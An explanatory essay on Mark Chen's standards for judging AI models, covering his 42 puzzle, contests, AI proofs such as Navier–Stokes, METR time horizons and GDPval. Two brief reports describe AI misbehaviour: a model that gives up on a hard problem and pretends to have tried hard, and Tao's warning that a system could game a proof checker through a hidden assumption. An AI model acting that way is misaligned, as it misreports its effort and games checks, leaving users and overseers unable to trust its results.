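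### The 42 problem

Chen also tests new models himself, as he explained in August 2025 in Berman's interview *Mark Chen* (2025). He asks a new model to build user interfaces and visual simulations, such as balls bouncing around a hexagon or a moving fluid, because he can quickly see whether the physics looks right. He also has it comment on and revise documents he is writing, to judge its sense of style and whether its writing is persuasive. These checks can reveal faults that grading against an answer key would miss, but they depend on one person's judgement.

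One of his favourite mathematics problems has a definite best answer. The task is to produce a random number from 0 to 41, each equally likely, using only random number generators modulo each prime below 42. The generator modulo 7, for instance, gives a number from 0 to 6. The goal is to use as few calls to these generators as possible on average.

An obvious solution uses the fact that 42 = 2 × 3 × 7. Calling each of those three generators once gives 42 equally likely combinations, one for each number, so this always takes three calls.

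Two calls modulo 41 are better. They give 41 × 41 = 1,681 equally likely pairs, enough to assign 40 to each of the 42 numbers, with one left over. If the leftover pair comes up, the procedure starts again. On average, this takes 2 × 1,681/1,680 calls, or about 2.0012.

The best solution removes the need to restart by letting the first result determine which generator to use next. It begins with a call modulo 41. After 21 of the 41 possible results, the second call is modulo 2, after another 14 it is modulo 3, and after the last 6 it is modulo 7. Each group produces 42 pairs, because 21 × 2, 14 × 3 and 6 × 7 all equal 42. Each number from 0 to 41 gets one pair from each group, so its probability is:

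(1/41)(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7) = (1/41)(41/42) = 1/42

This always takes exactly two calls, and no method can do better. Every result of a first call has a probability of at least 1/41, which is more than 1/42, so stopping there would make one of the numbers too likely.

The second solution is only 0.06% worse than the best one, so a score based on the average number of calls would barely distinguish them. A person reading the answers would see a much bigger difference. The three-call solution requires only factoring 42, the next requires the idea of discarding a leftover result, and the best requires noticing that the second call can depend on the first. Chen finds the problem useful because he can see this progression and judge how creative a model is, even when it doesn't reach the best solution.

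In August he said many models still couldn't get the problem "consistently right", which suggests that some occasionally did. In December, in Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), he said models came close to the best solution but he hadn't seen one "quite crack it". Both remarks are about 2025 models. Models that could nearly clear FrontierMath's hardest tier in September 2026 can probably solve the problem.

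However, a correct answer would now be hard to interpret, because a model that has read the solution can give the two-call answer without having any of the ideas behind it. In the December interview, Chen worried that announcing the problem might lead to models being trained on it, but he described it anyway. He had already explained it in August, and thought he had shared it on Twitter before that.

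One way to check for memorization is to change 42 to 30 and allow only primes below 30. The same trick would start with a call modulo 29, and each number would then need some combination of halves, thirds and fifths adding up to 29/30. That requires whole numbers a, b and c for which 15a + 10b + 6c = 29, and there are none. Starting with a smaller prime or using other primes for the second call doesn't help either, so no method can always finish in two calls. A model that had memorized the answer for 42 might wrongly answer that two calls are enough. But a model that had practised on thousands of similar puzzles could get both versions right without being any better at other kinds of mathematics.

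## What does he accept as evidence of reasoning and of useful work?

In 2025 Chen's favourite evidence of reasoning was success in mathematics and programming contests. By March 2026 he was saying that scientific research had replaced contests as the test. He judges useful work by how long a task the models can complete, and OpenAI also wants to measure economic effects. The discoveries of 2026 are strong evidence that the models can reason, but the evidence of economic value is more mixed.

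### Contests

In the a16z interview of September 2025, Chen and Pachocki called contest results the most exciting sign of progress that year. They described the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics and the programming contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder as "real world markers for success in future research", because many of the best researchers had done well in them (*From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*). They also liked that programming contests test whether someone can find new ideas in a limited time. Organizers write new problems for each contest, so a model that enters at the same time as the human contestants is unlikely to have trained on the answers.

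Some contests also produce a rating, which has no maximum score. In the o3 broadcast, as Coconote's transcript records, Chen gave o3 a rating of almost 2727 on the contest site Codeforces, against 1891 for o1. Under the Elo system, which Codeforces adapts, the chance that player A finishes ahead of player B is:

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

By this formula, o3 would finish ahead of o1 about 99% of the time. Chen said his own best rating, on a comparable site, was about 2500, which would give o3 a 79% chance of finishing ahead of him. One colleague was still rated above 3000, and o3 would have only a 17% chance against someone rated exactly 3000. o3's 2727 rating, like the FrontierMath score Chen announced that day, came from an aggressive test-time compute setting.

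OpenAI entered its models in three major contests in the summer of 2025. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, an experimental model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, just enough for gold. It had the same two sessions of four and a half hours as the contestants, with no internet or other tools, and former medallists marked its proofs for OpenAI. At the informatics olympiad, OpenAI entered a system of several models in a separate online track for AI, and its score would have placed it sixth among the human contestants. In AtCoder's ten-hour optimization final, OpenAI's entry came second to a human programmer.

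The first result is hard for outsiders to check. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, as saying that the organization could not validate the AI models' methods, including how much compute they used or whether people had helped. The AtCoder final comes closest to useful work. Its problem had no known perfect answer, so contestants looked for the best one they could find. According to TBPN Digest's summary of an August interview, *Mark Chen on GPT-5's reasoning leap, tool use* (2025), Chen compared this kind of contest to matching riders with drivers at Uber, where a slightly better answer saves money.

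Chen has noticed a problem with judging models by human contests. In the Core Memory interview, he recalled an informatics olympiad problem about messages that was so unusual he "didn't think the models would solve it at all", but it was one of the easier ones for them. He probably meant "Message", a 2024 problem in which one program has to send data to another while an adversary controls 15 of the 31 bits in every packet. Chen concluded that people and AI will work well together because they find different things easy.

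His observation also weakens the argument from researchers' careers. Talent and persistence help people in both contests and research, so success in one is a fair sign of success in the other. A model may win contests because it has practised on an enormous number of similar problems, and that practice may not help it choose a research question or work on it for months.

### Why mathematics became the test

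In the March 2026 conversation, Chen said "doing science is the eval now". OpenAI's *Terence Tao and Mark Chen on AI and Mathematical Discovery* (2026) confirms the wording. Chen chose mathematics because people can often verify a theorem and so be confident that the model has extended human knowledge. He said that physics involves a little more "handwaving" about which quantities are small enough to ignore, and that in biology it is less clear what counts as a breakthrough. He admitted that he wouldn't know how to verify a model's claim to the next breakthrough in machine learning, because only experiments and time could settle it.

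Mistakes also do little harm in mathematics. Tao pointed out that a failed proof does far less damage than a collapsed bridge, and Chen agreed. OpenAI's central aim is to use AI to develop stronger AI, but a badly chosen experiment in that work wastes a lot of money and compute. Chen therefore regards mathematics and physics as safe places to push the models.

The fields that Chen most wants to improve are harder to check than mathematics. He hopes that general reasoning in ordinary language will carry over from mathematics to subjects such as biology, but a proof alone can't show that it does.

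Chen's idea of training a model only on knowledge up to a past date could help fill the gap. He presented it as an offline version of First Proof, an experiment in which AI systems tried to prove research results that mathematicians had not yet published. With hindsight, he said, testers would know which techniques they were looking for and what creativity might look like. In biology, they could compare a model's hypotheses with later experiments.

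Chen acknowledged that choosing the cutoff date would be difficult. An early cutoff leaves much less text to train on, while a late one leaves few discoveries to test the model on, and some of their main ideas may already have appeared in talks or drafts. The moderator, OpenAI's James Donovan, added that a future theory might overturn the one historians now treat as right, so rewarding a model for reproducing past breakthroughs could lead it away from better ones. This matters less for theorems, because testers can check an unexpected proof directly.

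### From Erdős problems to Navier–Stokes

AI companies already had a large supply of open problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom's website collecting Paul Erdős's problems became an informal benchmark, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. In May 2026, a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had solved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars per problem.

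Later that month an OpenAI model disproved a much better-known conjecture, a limit Erdős proposed in 1946 on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". The disproof is better evidence of reasoning than a contest medal, since nobody had known the answer or a method that would reach it.

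A problem considered open may already have been solved, though. In December 2025, two amateurs believed that a model had solved Erdős Problem 333, until another user found that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Tao said in March that people frequently discovered such earlier proofs, and that nobody could be sure whether the AI had drawn on them.

When Chen wanted an example of an unmistakable breakthrough in that conversation, he named Navier–Stokes. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For a fluid of constant density they are:

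∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f, with ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity, and f is any outside force. The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid, and the right side gives the forces on it. Viscosity tends to smooth out the motion. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a smooth flow can still develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time.

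In September 2026, six months after Chen's remark, OpenAI proved that a fluid starting at rest can develop a singularity, in which its speed grows without limit while its total energy stays finite. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward and stretches like spaghetti as it speeds up. The outside force has to remain smooth, because an infinite force could create the singularity by itself.

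About 100 AI agents first worked for some 50 hours on the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, and found a singularity there. OpenAI then gave that result to a group of around 10,000 agents, which solved the Navier–Stokes problem about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

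The result meets Chen's standard for a breakthrough, but it is harder to interpret as a measurement of the model. OpenAI started agents on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, then moved them to the one that looked most promising. Its staff passed ideas between groups of agents and replaced the model with a newer version during the run. The agents also relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed, in which an infinite series of well-behaved solutions combines into one with a singularity. The remaining obstacle was to keep the force smooth. The proof shows what the whole system could achieve from that starting point, but it doesn't provide a success rate for comparing the model with another company's.

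### The dispute over credit

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced related results with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement. They had used several companies' models, including OpenAI's, and had a computer-checked proof for the Euler equations with an outside force by 22 August. OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that it later traced to the pair. It recognizes that their proof for that version of the Euler problem came first.

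Buckmaster's statement appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents might have benefited from work the pair had done with OpenAI's models. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen any of that work before its release, and that no specific user data was accessed. It said de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out.

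Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) treats this as a question of whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. It also matters for Chen's test. Outsiders can look for signs that a model knows the answers to a published benchmark, but they can't do that with private research conversations. An AI company would therefore have to show where its training data came from before anyone could be sure that a discovery was independent.

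### Checking proofs and choosing goals

Tao had warned in March that the need to check AI's output limits how useful it is. First Proof produced many attempted proofs, some terrible and some quite good, but there was no efficient way to judge how original they were. He said a system trained to satisfy even a formal proof checker might find a loophole, such as adding a hidden assumption. Nobody has an automatic way to check whether a definition is good or a conjecture is promising.

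He was also concerned about goals that are stated too narrowly. Mathematicians who ask for a proof usually also want people to fail, find examples, make connections with other work and share partial results. Tao compared using AI to taking a helicopter to a waterfall instead of hiking there. The passenger can get the photograph but misses the wildlife, the other hikers and the view of somewhere better to go next.

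Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They called AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark "detrimental to the science of mathematics" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*). The medallists accept that models now solve major open problems, but they object that solving problems is only a proxy for understanding. They also see the "mass production" of AI proofs as a danger to mathematical culture (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*).

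Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagrees with the claim that an unreadable proof has no value. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians already accept computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for one person to absorb. He expects communities of mathematicians to interpret AI proofs in the same way. His reply is reasonable, but interpreting a proof still takes human time, and a company that only wants to demonstrate its model has little reason to pay for that time.

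The declaration does little to weaken Chen's evidence of reasoning, but it is a much stronger objection to the idea that each solved problem is an equal amount of scientific progress. Open problems can also run out. Tao, quoted by Willison (2026), wrote that people are mining the good ones "in a non-renewable fashion", and that even a rumour can now trigger a huge AI effort. Testing AI on open problems will have harmed science if mathematicians respond by keeping promising ideas secret.

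### How long a task can a model finish?

Chen first cited a coding benchmark as evidence of usefulness. In December 2024 he said o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified showed that OpenAI was "climbing the frontier of utility". By March 2026, after OpenAI had given up that benchmark, he was describing progress as a climb up a graph that appears in both transcripts as the "meter plot". This is almost certainly the graph published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

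METR gives models a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures how long skilled people need for each task. It then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. In METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the horizon for 80% success was about a fifth as long. At that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours would have an 80% chance of completing a two-hour task and, on the same curve, about a 36% chance of completing a twenty-hour one.

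The study estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for the best model of March 2025 and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 METR estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval was wide because the model had solved so many of the tasks that too few hard ones remained to locate its limit. The graph that Chen prefers to benchmarks therefore also depends on a set of tasks that can saturate.

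These figures fit Chen's account that models could work for minutes in early 2025. He predicted that by early 2027 people would trust them with tasks that take a person several days. At METR's original pace, a 14.5-hour horizon would grow in a year to about 48 hours, or six working days. But trust requires more than an even chance of success, and the 80% horizon would be closer to ten hours. Epoch's early MirrorCode results suggest faster progress on software with clear tests, since models rebuilt a program that might take an engineer several weeks. Like MirrorCode's tasks, METR's are easier to grade and less messy than most jobs.

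Chen and Pachocki have also talked about how long a model can operate by itself. This is a different measure, because a fast model might finish a person's week of work in an hour, while a poor one might run for a week and achieve nothing. Chen said in March that a model sometimes makes a few attempts at a hard problem, gives up and pretends to have tried hard. The number of agents matters too. If all 10,000 agents had run for the full 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, they would have worked 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years, a kind of effort that no point on METR's graph describes.

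### Economic value

In the a16z interview, Chen and Pachocki said their next evals would involve "actual movement on things that are economically relevant". OpenAI published one attempt at this, GDPval, the same day. It covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, with tasks such as writing a legal brief or preparing a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work. Other professionals in the same occupation compare a model's result with a human expert's, without knowing which is which.

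At first, the best model on GDPval, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons. By March 2026, OpenAI had reported 83% for GPT-5.4. Chen does not appear to have commented publicly on GDPval, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's approach than of his own views.

GDPval is closer to ordinary work than an olympiad, but its score measures the quality of a finished document. Nobody has to pay for the result or live with its consequences. The model also receives the instructions and files it needs, whereas an employee often has to find out what the client wants. In *OpenAI’s Research Playbook*, Chen said that models lack much of the context people have, and that getting AI to apply what it learns from one task to the next, as people do naturally, is still a research problem.

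In the March conversation, an OpenAI speaker, apparently Chen, gave a more direct example from biology, saying that AI had helped a partner company make protein synthesis 40% more cost-efficient. A company can check such a figure against its own accounts, but one successful project is little evidence of how often others succeed.

Results across whole companies are less impressive. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. This is compatible with the GDPval result. If a model saves two-thirds of the time on tasks that make up a tenth of someone's job, the employee saves less than 7% of the working week, and the company gains only if it puts that time to good use. Competition may also pass the savings to customers, a real economic benefit that doesn't appear in profits. The survey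 question is also crude, because a company that moves from a tiny gain to a large one counts the same in both years. Even so, if economic movement is the test, the flat 37% is a much weaker result than 83% on GDPval.
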